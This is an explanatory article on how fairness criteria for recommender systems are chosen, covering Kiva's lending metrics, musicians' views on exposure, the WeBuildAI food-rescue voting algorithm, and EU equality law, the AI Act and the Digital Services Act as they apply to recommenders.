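### From equal opportunity to a funding rate

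Some employees described equal opportunity as finding and filling gaps in funding. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest tracking funding rates by borrowers' demographics, region, type of loan and lending partner. One simple version is:

funding rate of a group = the group's fully funded loans ÷ all the group's loans on the site

Suppose Kiva lists 800 loans to women and 200 to men, and lenders fully fund 760 and 150 of them. The funding rates are then 95% for women and 75% for men. To close this 20-percentage-point gap, Kiva would have to promote loans to men. Yet about 80% of its loans have historically gone to women, because women around the world have less access to finance. If equal opportunity means equal access to finance worldwide, the gap on the site may be helping to correct a larger one elsewhere. But one employee added that in some countries a man may be a household's only earner.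 Smith and colleagues found that the interviews did not settle whether equal opportunity means an equal chance on the site or in the world, and the formula cannot settle it either.

The rate also doesn't measure how borrowers fare. Lending partners have already paid out most of the loans on the site, and they use the money from Kiva's lenders to make new ones. A woman whose request fails may therefore already have her loan, while someone who asks the same partner next year may go without. The figures also leave out anyone the partner turned away.

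Larger loans need more lenders in the same amount of time, since a request usually stays up for thirty days whatever its size. At $25 per lender, a $500 loan needs twenty lenders and a $5,000 loan needs two hundred. A group that asks for larger sums may therefore have a lower funding rate even if lenders have nothing against it. Some efforts towards equal opportunity don't involve ranking, such as translation for borrowers who don't speak English and technical help for elderly ones.

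Other metrics also leave out relevant information. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022), a study of photographs on Kiva, describes the platform's aims as more transactions and a more equitable distribution of funds across borrowers. The number of transactions doesn't measure how much good each loan does. An equal distribution of money would be odd if one borrower had asked for ten times as much as another.

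Kiva can still use a low funding rate to decide where to look for possible unfairness. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues want employees who understand fairness differently to discuss such figures, a more modest use than letting the rate determine the ranking. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) goes further. It combines several definitions of fairness in one recommender, using methods from the theory of collective decisions, and tests the recommender on datasets. A designer using such a method still has to choose which definitions to include and which rule to combine them with.

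### What Kiva's staff chose to measure

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues based their suggestions on workshops with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. The participants considered search results for a new lender and emails to an existing one. For each, they listed the factors that affect fairness, picked the three most important, and described what the results or emails would look like with those priorities.

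The participants' most popular indicators were the funding rates of loans that were nearly funded or about to expire, and lender conversion, which one participant explained as turning people into regular lenders. Any company would want its users to return, but the participants argued that returning lenders also help borrowers because more loans get funded. That may be true overall, but conversion could rise every year while the same groups of borrowers kept missing out on funding.

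Workshop participants also raised concerns that have little to do with who gets the money. The researchers organised these using organisational justice, a theory of workplace fairness that covers how people are treated and how decisions are made as well as the results. One participant thought it unfair that a large, clear picture of a smiling face attracts more lenders. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. The proposed indicators therefore include the emotion that a borrower's photograph conveys and the share of lenders who search for themselves instead of relying on recommendations. A funding rate would count a borrower as a success even if she found the picture the site used to raise the money humiliating.

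### What musicians call fair

In music streaming, researchers already had a standard way to judge fairness to item providers. *Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation* (2020) compared how recommenders treat mainstream, moderately popular and niche artists, and argued that bias towards popular music can give artists unfair exposure. Rampisela's *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025) says that evaluators usually base fairness to items on exposure, and often adopt measures without knowing which kinds of recommendations would score best or worst. Burke and colleagues say that fairness metrics generally don't come from consulting stakeholders.

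Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *What is fair?*, interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men, between December 2019 and March 2020. All nine had started their careers in Spain, Uruguay or Cuba. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists’ Voices*, asked 17 musicians in the Netherlands mostly the same questions, in 14 interviews in early 2022.

| Issue | Spanish-speaking market | Netherlands |
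|---|---|---|
| Recommending less popular artists | All in favour | General agreement |
| Explaining how recommendations work | Several asked for it | Most wanted more |
| Control over which of their songs to promote | Most wanted it | Most wanted it |
| Promoting women to reach a gender balance | All in favour | Nine in favour, six against, two undecided |
| Promoting local music | Broad support, but no agreement on quotas | Divided |
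| Changing listeners' musical tastes | Opposed | All wanted platforms to broaden them |

Artists who agreed on a goal could still disagree about how the software should pursue it. One Uruguayan musician proposed supporting local music by favouring artists within a certain distance of the listener, perhaps 5,000 kilometres, because culture doesn't stop at borders. A musician from Cuba wanted to reverse the usual quota so that listeners in large markets would have to hear music from small ones. The two rules would bring a small country's music to different listeners.

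The Spanish-speaking artists also disagreed about whether platforms should recommend artists more often if they have recorded more music. Three said yes, four said no and two were unsure. The answer affects how to calculate exposure. If every song gets equal exposure, an artist with 100 songs gets ten times as much as an artist with 10. If exposure is instead equal for every artist, each song by the artist with 10 appears ten times as often as each song by the other. One musician instead wanted thirty albums to earn an artist more recommendations only if the albums differed from one another.

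Gender balance is hard to measure with the available data. Ferraro and colleagues note that information about artists' gender is scarce for new and little-known musicians, so a measured balance may mostly describe famous ones. Guessing gender from a recording is also risky. A Dutch metal musician objected that listeners in her genre cannot always tell whether a man or a woman is singing.

### What exposure doesn't measure

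One musician in the 2021 study complained that a streaming service's automatic "radio" mixed his band's songs with those of artists whose ideology he rejects. An exposure metric would count every play on that playlist as a gain for him. He also disliked that the service put ten-year-old songs at the top of his profile because they were his most played. Another musician wanted listeners to learn where a song came from, such as the particular neighbourhoods of Los Angeles and New York that produced 1990s hip-hop. Ferraro and colleagues regard context and control as matters of system design that changing the algorithm alone would not address.

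The Dutch musicians worried about losing contact with their audience. One said that many colleagues had huge numbers of plays but no bookings or social media followers, because people heard them on playlists without noticing who was performing. Those musicians would count as successful by exposure and inclusion in playlists, two of the sample measures that Burke and colleagues list for artists.

Several also felt pressure to write shorter or more accessible songs because these did better on streaming services. A diversity metric calculated from the existing catalogue would leave out any songs they didn't write as a result. To detect this loss, researchers would have to compare new releases over many years or ask musicians what they had stopped writing.

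### Asking item providers to assess the metrics

Researchers can also choose the metric with item providers, instead of translating their complaints into one afterwards. Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024), in *Recommend Me?*, held four focus groups with people who post content online and people who use dating apps. The participants described how they experienced unfairness, then worked with the researchers on goals, definitions and metrics that might capture it. The researchers also examined how well the metrics would work in practice. On dating apps, each person is both a user and an item, so a rule that shows someone's profile to more people also changes whose profiles that person sees.

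A metric has some face validity if providers recognise their complaint in it, but their approval is weaker evidence that it is fair to others. Ferraro and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, even after the researchers told them it was heavily biased against a demographic group. Content creators may likewise prefer whichever metric makes their treatment look worst. It might help to ask them to assess a metric without knowing how they would score on it, and to include both creators who have done well under the current system and creators who have done badly.

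Stakeholders' values can differ widely even where little money is at stake, as on Monasterium.net, a digital archive of historical charters. *Value Identification in Multistakeholder Recommender Systems for Humanities and Historical Research* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) lists values drawn from earlier literature, work on the platform and contact with its stakeholders. Editors want visibility and prestige for their work, while researchers want relevant and accurate recommendations that lead to new questions. A recommender that serves most researchers well may rarely show charters that few people study, even if an editor has spent years on them. *Challenges in Implementing a Recommender System for Historical Research in the Humanities* (2024) leaves turning these lists into an evaluation to future work.

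### How much interviews can establish

Interviews revealed concerns that ratings and clicks could not have shown, such as a musician's objection to the music his songs were placed alongside. But samples of 9, 17 or 23 people are small. Researchers usually reply that they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews raise no new concerns, and that they aim to identify concerns, not estimate how many people share them.

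Interviews with nine artists will probably reveal common concerns. If half of all artists would mention a topic, the chance that nine artists picked at random would all leave it out is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. If only a tenth would mention it, the chance rises to 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Interviews this few can easily miss minority concerns, which may be the ones that matter most for fairness.

Interviews that reach saturation on topics may also miss some opinions about them. The nine musicians in the first study all supported gender balance, but six of the 17 in the second opposed intervening to achieve it. If a third of the artists in the Spanish-speaking market had been opposed, the chance of nine picked at random all being in favour would have been less than 3%, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference. The two musical cultures may differ. But neither sample was random, and Dinnissen and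 Bauer warn that volunteers may differ from other artists and that people may say what they think an interviewer wants to hear.

The two studies may agree on some points partly because the second started with the first one's questions and labels. Repeating the interviews in another country was still useful, because it showed that a platform should not treat the first group's consensus on gender as the view of musicians in general.

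A more serious problem at Kiva is that employees spoke for borrowers. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues defend interviewing employees by arguing that they understand the trade-offs and will make the decisions, and that different employees work closely with different groups. The researchers could not access lenders' details for privacy reasons, and interviewing borrowers around the world would have raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. They suggest working with local organisations or letting people contribute remotely in their own time, but warn that this could give too much influence to whoever is most vocal or available. The earlier *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) interviewed users about fairness with Kiva as the example, which helps to represent lenders but not borrowers.

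How much this matters depends on what the employees were describing. Kiva can check its records if they say that loans in one region fill slowly, but those records can't show whether a borrower would accept a slower loan to keep her family's story off the internet. She may also care more about the interest rate than about how quickly she is funded. One employee worried that a focus on repayment would favour lending partners that charge high interest, but only borrowers can say how they would weigh high interest against getting a loan at all.

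People also adapt their wishes to what they think is possible. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Some Dutch musicians expected little from streaming services. One wanted artists' profiles to link to their social media accounts but thought the platforms would probably never provide this. Another saw no benefit in knowing how recommendations work, since artists could not influence them anyway. A designer who took that answer literally might drop transparency from the criteria, even though the musician's real complaint was that artists lack power over recommendations.

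The interviewers tried to get past such limits. Dinnissen and Bauer asked artists what they would do if they could control who heard which of their songs, and Ferraro and colleagues proposed specific alternatives to current practice. Both studies also began with a short introduction to recommender systems, which gives people a better idea of what the technology can do but might also lead them to treat today's services as the natural starting point. Modest wishes can also come from thinking about what listeners will put up with rather than from resignation, as may be true of an artist who wants only a fifth of recommendations to be unfamiliar.

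A metric that comes from interviews still needs testing in use. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues planned to build a dashboard of their indicators for Kiva's staff but had not done so when they published. Their participants could not predict how improving one indicator would affect the others, and one suggested experimenting with the weights to find out. Kiva could show some lenders more loans from a neglected region and compare how many of those loans get funded and how many of the lenders return. It would also need to follow its lending partners long enough to see whether they make more loans there, and to ask borrowers whether the change was an improvement, because the employees who chose the indicators could only guess.

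## 412 Food Rescue: criteria set by the people affected

Designers can learn what people value by interviewing them, but the designers still decide what to do with the answers. Researchers in Pittsburgh tried to give part of that decision to the people affected. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that keeps surplus food out of landfill. When a shop has food close to its expiry date, it calls the organisation. A dispatcher picks a shelter, food pantry or other charity to receive the food, and a volunteer who has signed up through an app drives it there.

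On a busy day, a dispatcher had to match more than 100 donations with charities. Dispatchers often made the convenient choice, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted software to recommend charities for each donation, which makes the dispatcher the user and the charities the items. But its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest charity would save volunteers time but send more food to places that need it less.

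In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people affected to strike that balance. Over a year they worked with 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient charities, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple as one).

### A model of each person's judgement

The researchers first needed a list of features, meaning facts about a donation or a charity that the software could take into account. They started from earlier interviews about fair allocation and kept the features that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. Eight remained:

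- travel time
- the number of clients the charity serves
- the poverty rate where its clients live
- the median income there
- access to fresh food there
- weeks since the charity's last donation
- its donations over the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread

The researchers left out charities' addresses and types, because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudiced answers.

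Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of charities and said which one should get the donation. One might be ten minutes away in a neighbourhood with little poverty, and the other forty minutes away in a poor one. From these choices, software estimated how much weight the participant gave to each feature. A charity's score is the weighted sum:

score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + w₈ × feature₈

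People do not choose consistently, so the Thurstone-Mosteller model assumes that a person perceives each score with some random error. She nearly always picks the charity with the higher score when the two scores are far apart, but her choice is almost random when they are close. Using this model, the software looks for the weights that best fit her answers.

Fifteen participants also wrote explicit rules that assigned points to each feature. The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average and the written rules predicted 78%. Guessing would get 50%. One person's learned model predicted only 56%. After seeing where the two models disagreed, ten participants chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their own rules.

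The same person could express different values under the two methods. One employee's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She decided that the learned model was closer to what mattered in practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, although they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. Selecting the more accurate model would have overruled him. He trusted his rules more than his case-by-case answers because he believed that policy should follow from principles.

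### Combining the models with a Borda count

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available charities. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for position. If there are m charities, the one in position k on a ranking gets m − k points, so the last gets none. The charity with the highest total comes first.

Suppose an employee, a volunteer and a charity worker each have a model, and three charities could take a donation.

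| Charity | Employee | Volunteer | Charity worker | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 1st (2 points) | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) | 3 |
| Shelter | 3rd (0) | 1st (2) | 1st (2) | 4 |
| After-school club | 2nd (1) | 2nd (1) | 3rd (0) | 2 |

The shelter wins if every vote counts equally. But every participant except one thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they wanted to give staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient charities 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11, and the researchers used those figures.

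If the three people in the example cast their groups' votes, the pantry gets 2 × 46 + 1 × 24 = 116 points, the shelter gets 2 × 19 + 2 × 24 = 86, and the club gets 46 + 19 = 65, so the pantry now wins. Even if the donors used their 11 votes to rank the shelter first and the pantry last, the shelter would reach only 108 points. The pantry would still win, although the shelter would rank above it on 54 of the 100 votes, because the charities put the pantry second while the staff put the shelter last.

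Nearly all participants gave staff the most influence because staff manage the whole operation. Three employees shared 46 votes and eight charity representatives shared 24, so each employee had about five times as many votes as each representative. The dispatcher sees the top twelve charities, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

### What the algorithm would have done

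The researchers ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its first choices with the dispatchers' choices. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every charity gets the same number of donations and 100 if one charity gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per charity | 2 | 4 |
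| Most donations to one charity | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations to the half of charities that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food much more evenly and sent it to somewhat poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. Choosing charities at random spread food more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but it ignores need and distance.

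This was a simulation, so charities could not turn the food down. The algorithm avoided charities that were closed or did not take that type of food, but a real dispatcher also has to find one that answers the phone. The figures are good evidence that software can distribute food more evenly than busy dispatchers. They don't show that voting produced better weights, because the researchers did not compare the result with weights that a single expert might have chosen for the same features.

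Participants' attitudes are more direct evidence about the voting. According to *WeBuildAI*, all of them said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about travel time, but learned from the models that many did not. Employees also learned from the models that they disagreed about whether to favour large charities.

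One volunteer was less content after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the organisation less. She also had no way to tell whether other people had built their models as carefully as she had. Participants' approval of the Borda count is weaker evidence for the method because three of them had trouble thinking of any alternative.

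### Consultation and authority

In Pittsburgh, participants had a share of the authority over what counted as a good recommendation. A participant who changed her weights changed the ranking, whether or not the researchers agreed with her. Researchers only consulted Kiva's employees and the musicians, collecting their opinions and then deciding what to do.

*Recommending With, Not For* places such arrangements on a spectrum from consultation, through involvement and participation, to co-production, where participants have an equal say in a project's goals and outcomes. The Pittsburgh project did not reach co-production. The researchers chose the features and the evaluation measures, and 412 Food Rescue could decide whether to use the algorithm.

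The organisation's later software shows why that last power matters. Its platform, Food Rescue Hero, now has a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Lee. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* explains that the tool removes charities that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have waited a long time. The description doesn't mention votes. The tool also leaves out data on neighbourhood food insecurity, the kind of need that the discontented volunteer most wanted to count, for the practical reason that some regions lack consistent figures.

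Ridge, writing for the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that deliveries to the quarter of charities receiving the fewest have doubled since the tool was introduced. This is encouraging, but unusually low counts tend to recover anyway, and donations were growing overall. Food Rescue Hero's *One Million Food Rescues* (2026) announced that volunteers across North America had completed a million deliveries through the platform, so the operator's choice of factors now affects far more people than took part in the Pittsburgh study.

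### The argument for sharing authority

*Recommending With, Not For* argues for giving the people affected a larger role than the Pittsburgh participants had. Its argument is mainly about recommenders meant to do social good. Designers who decide alone what counts as good may impose their idea of it on people who don't share it. Users can't correct that idea by clicking, because the designers also decide which behaviour to measure and how to interpret it.

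The paper also argues that the people affected know things that designers do not. For example, teachers looking for real-world texts for their pupils told researchers that search engines often led them to paywalled pages, and that they wanted to filter texts by reading level. The paper proposes that teachers help design the metrics as well as the page layout. It also hypothesizes that people may trust a system more if their community had a say in it.

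These reasons do not all support the same conclusion. If the reason is that teachers know more about classrooms, a designer can consult them. But the risk that designers will impose their own values is a reason to give the people affected power over the criteria, since even a well-informed designer can impose values.

Under the paper's proposal, the people affected would help decide whether a recommender is needed, what data it uses, how to measure success and whether it works well enough to launch. Designers would explain what is technically possible and the consequences of each choice, but would not have the final say. The paper acknowledges that even experienced designers find metrics hard to interpret, that the approach may conflict with a company's need for revenue, and that it will probably have to start with small systems.

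In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 AI projects in which the people affected could influence decisions. These people helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but helped develop the model in only 9. The catalogue relies mainly on English and German sources, so it is not a complete count, but it suggests that the Pittsburgh project, where participants' judgements became the model, is unusual.

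In recent work on recommenders, researchers have shared authority with the people affected in smaller ways. In the Kiva workshops, Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues found that each group of employees could agree on three indicators of fairness but not on an overall judgement that combined them. A Borda count would have produced an overall judgement, but the employees might not have accepted it.

NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, asks thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, plan to build on this by asking a representative sample of Australians to rate how important news stories are to them and to the public. Software would extend the ratings to other stories, and a recommender could use them in its ranking. The public's judgements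 would count directly, but the researchers write the questions and first give respondents a short description of the public interest.

Social media users could also vote on how the feed is ranked. In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose a "daily algorithm ballot" to set temporary priorities, such as more local news.

### When the same minority always loses

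*Generative Social Choice* (2023) classifies the food rescue project as "virtual democracy", in which software predicts how people would vote on each decision and combines the predictions. Other examples concern self-driving cars and kidney exchange. Because the same people's predicted votes are used for every decision, a minority can lose every time. If 70% of the votes always favour the nearer of two charities and 30% favour the poorer one, the nearer one wins every donation. A parliamentary minority can trade its support on one bill for help with another, but virtual democracy doesn't allow such trades.

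A different voting rule might help. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies rules that aim to give groups influence in proportion to their size over a series of decisions. Under such a rule, the 30% would get their way on about three donations in ten. *Jury Learning* (2022) points to the safeguards that governments use, such as a second legislative chamber. Discussion is another option. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) cites two works which argue that people reach better outcomes when they deliberate as well as vote, and Lee and colleagues think that polarised groups may need to do both.

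Voters might also misstate their views to benefit themselves. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely to work, because no voter can foresee which donations her model will affect. However, a large pantry doesn't need to foresee particular donations to gain from a rule that favours large charities. Its representative has only about three votes out of 100, which limits the damage.

### Who votes, and on what

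The clients who eat the food had no vote, so charity staff spoke on their behalf, as Kiva's employees did for borrowers. Lee and colleagues explain that clients seldom know how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue didn't have their contact details. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers. They planned to recruit clients and more people from minorities for the next version.

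*Recommending With, Not For* suggests asking the first participants which groups are missing. An organiser still has to choose those first participants, but can publish the choice and let outsiders challenge it. A representative sample, as in the Australian plan, reduces the bias towards people who volunteer, though someone must still decide which population to sample. Someone must also choose which features participants can weight. A participant who thought clients' dietary needs should matter could not give them any weight, because they were not on the list of features.

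Taking part also takes time. The full series of individual sessions took at least four hours, for which the researchers paid $10 an hour, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. Their models still counted, but these participants had less chance to correct them. But a finished model can vote on any number of donations, and about seventy hours of participants' time produced a ranking method that the researchers could apply to five months of deliveries. Lee and colleagues don't recommend participation for every decision. If everyone agreed that the only goal was to shorten volunteers' journeys, for example, a vote would be unnecessary.

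People can choose a bad criterion even in a fair vote. If most participants had been prejudiced against a neighbourhood and the software had used addresses, the Borda count would have produced a ranking that reflected their prejudice. The researchers prevented this by restricting what people could vote on.

A defender of voting can reply that people disagree about what is right, and that having a say gives those who lose a reason to accept the result, as the discontented volunteer did. Having a say is a good reason to respect a choice between reasonable ways of balancing need and distance, but it does not show that the choice was correct. It also would not oblige a charity to accept losing donations because of its clients' race. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting votes to what is compatible with principles that everyone can accept, but do not settle how to set those limits. An ordinary vote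 could not secure the limits, because the majority they are supposed to restrain could vote to remove them.

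## European law: requirements that cannot be traded away

Law can set requirements for a recommender that its stakeholders cannot vote to waive, and these requirements also apply to companies that consult no stakeholders. A recommender that breaks them is unacceptable even if its users love it. In the European Union, the requirements come mainly from equality law, which forbids discrimination; the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk; and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms.

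### Rights and benefits

In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi classify the ethical problems of recommenders by whether they affect people's rights or their utility (how much they benefit), and by whether they harm people immediately or only expose them to a risk of harm.

| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Inaccurate recommendations | A/B testing |
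| Rights | Unfair treatment | Leaks of sensitive information |

An evaluator can weigh one benefit against another, as when a film service accepts slightly less accurate recommendations in return for more variety. A right limits such trades. Suppose a job portal finds that a new recommender saves recruiters forty hours a month but passes over qualified women because they are women. Enough saved hours would outweigh the discrimination if it were just one drawback among others. But if women have a right not to be treated this way, no number of hours can outweigh it, and the portal has to rule out the new system before it compares the others on speed.

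The table doesn't establish that rights come first. Milano and colleagues write that an evaluator has to balance effects on rights and utility across all stakeholders. They limit the rest of their paper to utility since designers more often build in judgements about consequences, arguably because these are easier to implement. Precision and recall are judgements of this kind, so a team that picks its criteria from the usual metrics will probably leave out rights.

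Lawmakers do weigh benefits when they decide where to set a limit. In November 2026, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. But once such a law is in force, a company must comply even if it weighs the benefits differently.

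### Recommending candidates to recruiters

Burke and colleagues use the example of a job portal that recommends candidates for an open position. The recruiter is the user and the job seekers are the item providers. The hiring company is a downstream stakeholder even though it pays for the service, because the recruiter's choices determine whom it can hire. The government is a third party, but its rules on discrimination bind the portal.

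EU equality law prohibits discrimination in recruitment based on sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, and the law allows only narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. An employer may be able to justify requiring fluent German for a helpline job, but not for a job that involves little talking. Applying this test involves some weighing, but a court can review it, and the recruiter's convenience is rarely enough to justify a rule.

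The AI Act adds duties for the companies that develop and use the software. It calls the developer the "provider", another meaning of that word. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment software, such as tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. For instance, a tool that only performs a minor preparatory task may be exempt, but not if it profiles people. A system that predicts who suits a job almost certainly does profile people.

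Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records and make human oversight possible, but the Act sets no minimum score for fairness. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of high-risk systems, and equality law applies in the meantime.

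### The group-fairness test

Burke and colleagues show how a government might check a candidate recommender for gender fairness. The test compares the chances that qualified people in two groups have of hearing from a recruiter:

gap = P(contacted | qualified and not male) − P(contacted | qualified and male)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". The closer the gap is to zero, the fairer the system is by this measure. Burke and colleagues describe fairness as an equal chance that the system suggests a candidate to the recruiter, but their formula counts candidates whom the recruiter contacts, which can give a different result.

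Suppose 200 men and 80 women meet the requirements in a job posting. The system suggests 70 of them, and the recruiter contacts the first 30 on the list.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who meet the requirements | 200 | 80 |
| Candidates the system suggests | 50 | 20 |
| Chance that the system suggests a qualified candidate | 25% | 25% |
| Candidates the recruiter contacts | 28 | 2 |
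| Chance that the recruiter contacts a qualified candidate | 14% | 2.5% |

The gap in suggestions is zero, so the system passes on that measure. The gap in contacts is 11.5 percentage points, because the system put most of the women near the bottom of the list. A portal that tested only its suggestions would miss this. If the order had been fair and the recruiter had skipped the women, the gap in contacts would be the same, but the recruiter would be responsible. An evaluator therefore needs both figures and the positions on the list.

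The order of a list can be unfair even when contact rates are equal. A recruiter who wrote to all 70 would reach 25% of each group, but if she worked down the list over two weeks, the men at the top might have had interviews before the women at the bottom had heard of the job.

### Who counts as qualified

The test takes the definition of "qualified" as given. Burke and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that assessing whether a candidate meets the requirements may itself be complex. Much of the unfairness may also arise in that assessment.

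Suppose the posting requires five years of unbroken experience, but people who took time off to look after children could do the job just as well. Without the word "unbroken", 220 men and 160 women would qualify. The system's 50 men and 20 women would then be 22.7% and 12.5% of the qualified candidates, a gap of about ten percentage points. The original test found no gap because it had already excluded half of these women. The metric takes the requirement as given, but under equality law the requirement could be indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

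Combining several jobs can hide unfairness too. Suppose 100 men and 100 women qualify for a manager's job, and another 100 of each qualify for an assistant's job. The system suggests 30 men and 10 women as managers, and 10 men and 30 women as assistants. Overall it suggests 40 of the 200 qualified men and 40 of the 200 qualified women, so it passes with a gap of zero.

Someone also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. If 200 qualified men and 80 qualified women each have a 25% chance of a suggestion, luck alone would produce a gap of more than 11 percentage points between the two groups' suggestion rates about one time in twenty. Fair systems would therefore often fail a strict limit, but loosening it would let some unfair systems pass, especially for jobs with few qualified applicants.

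A portal that fails the test may not be able to fix the problem by moving every woman up the list. In the Kalanke case in 1995, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in areas where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in the Marschall case, the court accepted a similar rule because the rule allowed exceptions based on an individual man's circumstances. An automatic bonus for women might therefore infringe men's rights. Removing the demand for unbroken experience would widen the pool without treating anyone differently because of their sex.

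The test also requires data about candidates' characteristics. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, so a portal may not know whether it treats ethnic minorities fairly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing data to detect certain biases. Protecting the right to equal treatment in this way intrudes somewhat on the right to privacy, and lawmakers had to decide how much intrusion to allow.

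Burke and colleagues would involve the other stakeholders in deciding what fairness means and which characteristics matter. Stakeholders can add characteristics, such as long-term unemployment, to those the law already protects, but they cannot remove any of the legally protected ones, even if every recruiter and employer agrees.

### What large platforms owe their users

A music or video feed is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the DSA covers many of these feeds. The DSA's rules apply to online platforms that distribute what their users post, and are strictest for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

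All but the smallest platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring platforms to explain, with reasons, what makes a recommendation good. But this duty only requires disclosure, so a platform can comply by truthfully explaining that it ranks posts by predicted engagement to keep people on the site, though users may find that a poor reason.

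The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. This version could show the newest posts, or the same popular videos to everyone. The requirement is meant to let people refuse profiling, whether or not that improves their recommendations. The alternative feed may well be worse, since chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained more untrustworthy material. The requirement also does little for most users, because they never change their settings.

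The duty to assess systemic risk does not depend on users' choices. Every year, the largest platforms must examine whether their services, including the design of their recommenders, endanger fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. This wording leaves room for trade-offs, so the duty is less absolute than the ban on direct discrimination. Unlike with ordinary product decisions, however, the company has to put the risks in writing, and a regulator can reject its answer.

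The DSA also requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, which contain more than sixty pages of measures that platforms may take to comply. These include making minors' accounts private by default and changing recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content. The guidelines also advise platforms to rely more on what minors say they want to see than on how they behave.

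### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

In 2026 the Commission began to challenge the design of recommenders directly. In February it provisionally found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could cause. The Commission wanted changes to the basic design and thought optional controls might not be enough (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook, including their recommendation algorithms (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

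A second set of findings about TikTok's recommendations, issued on 6 November 2026, concerned "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition.

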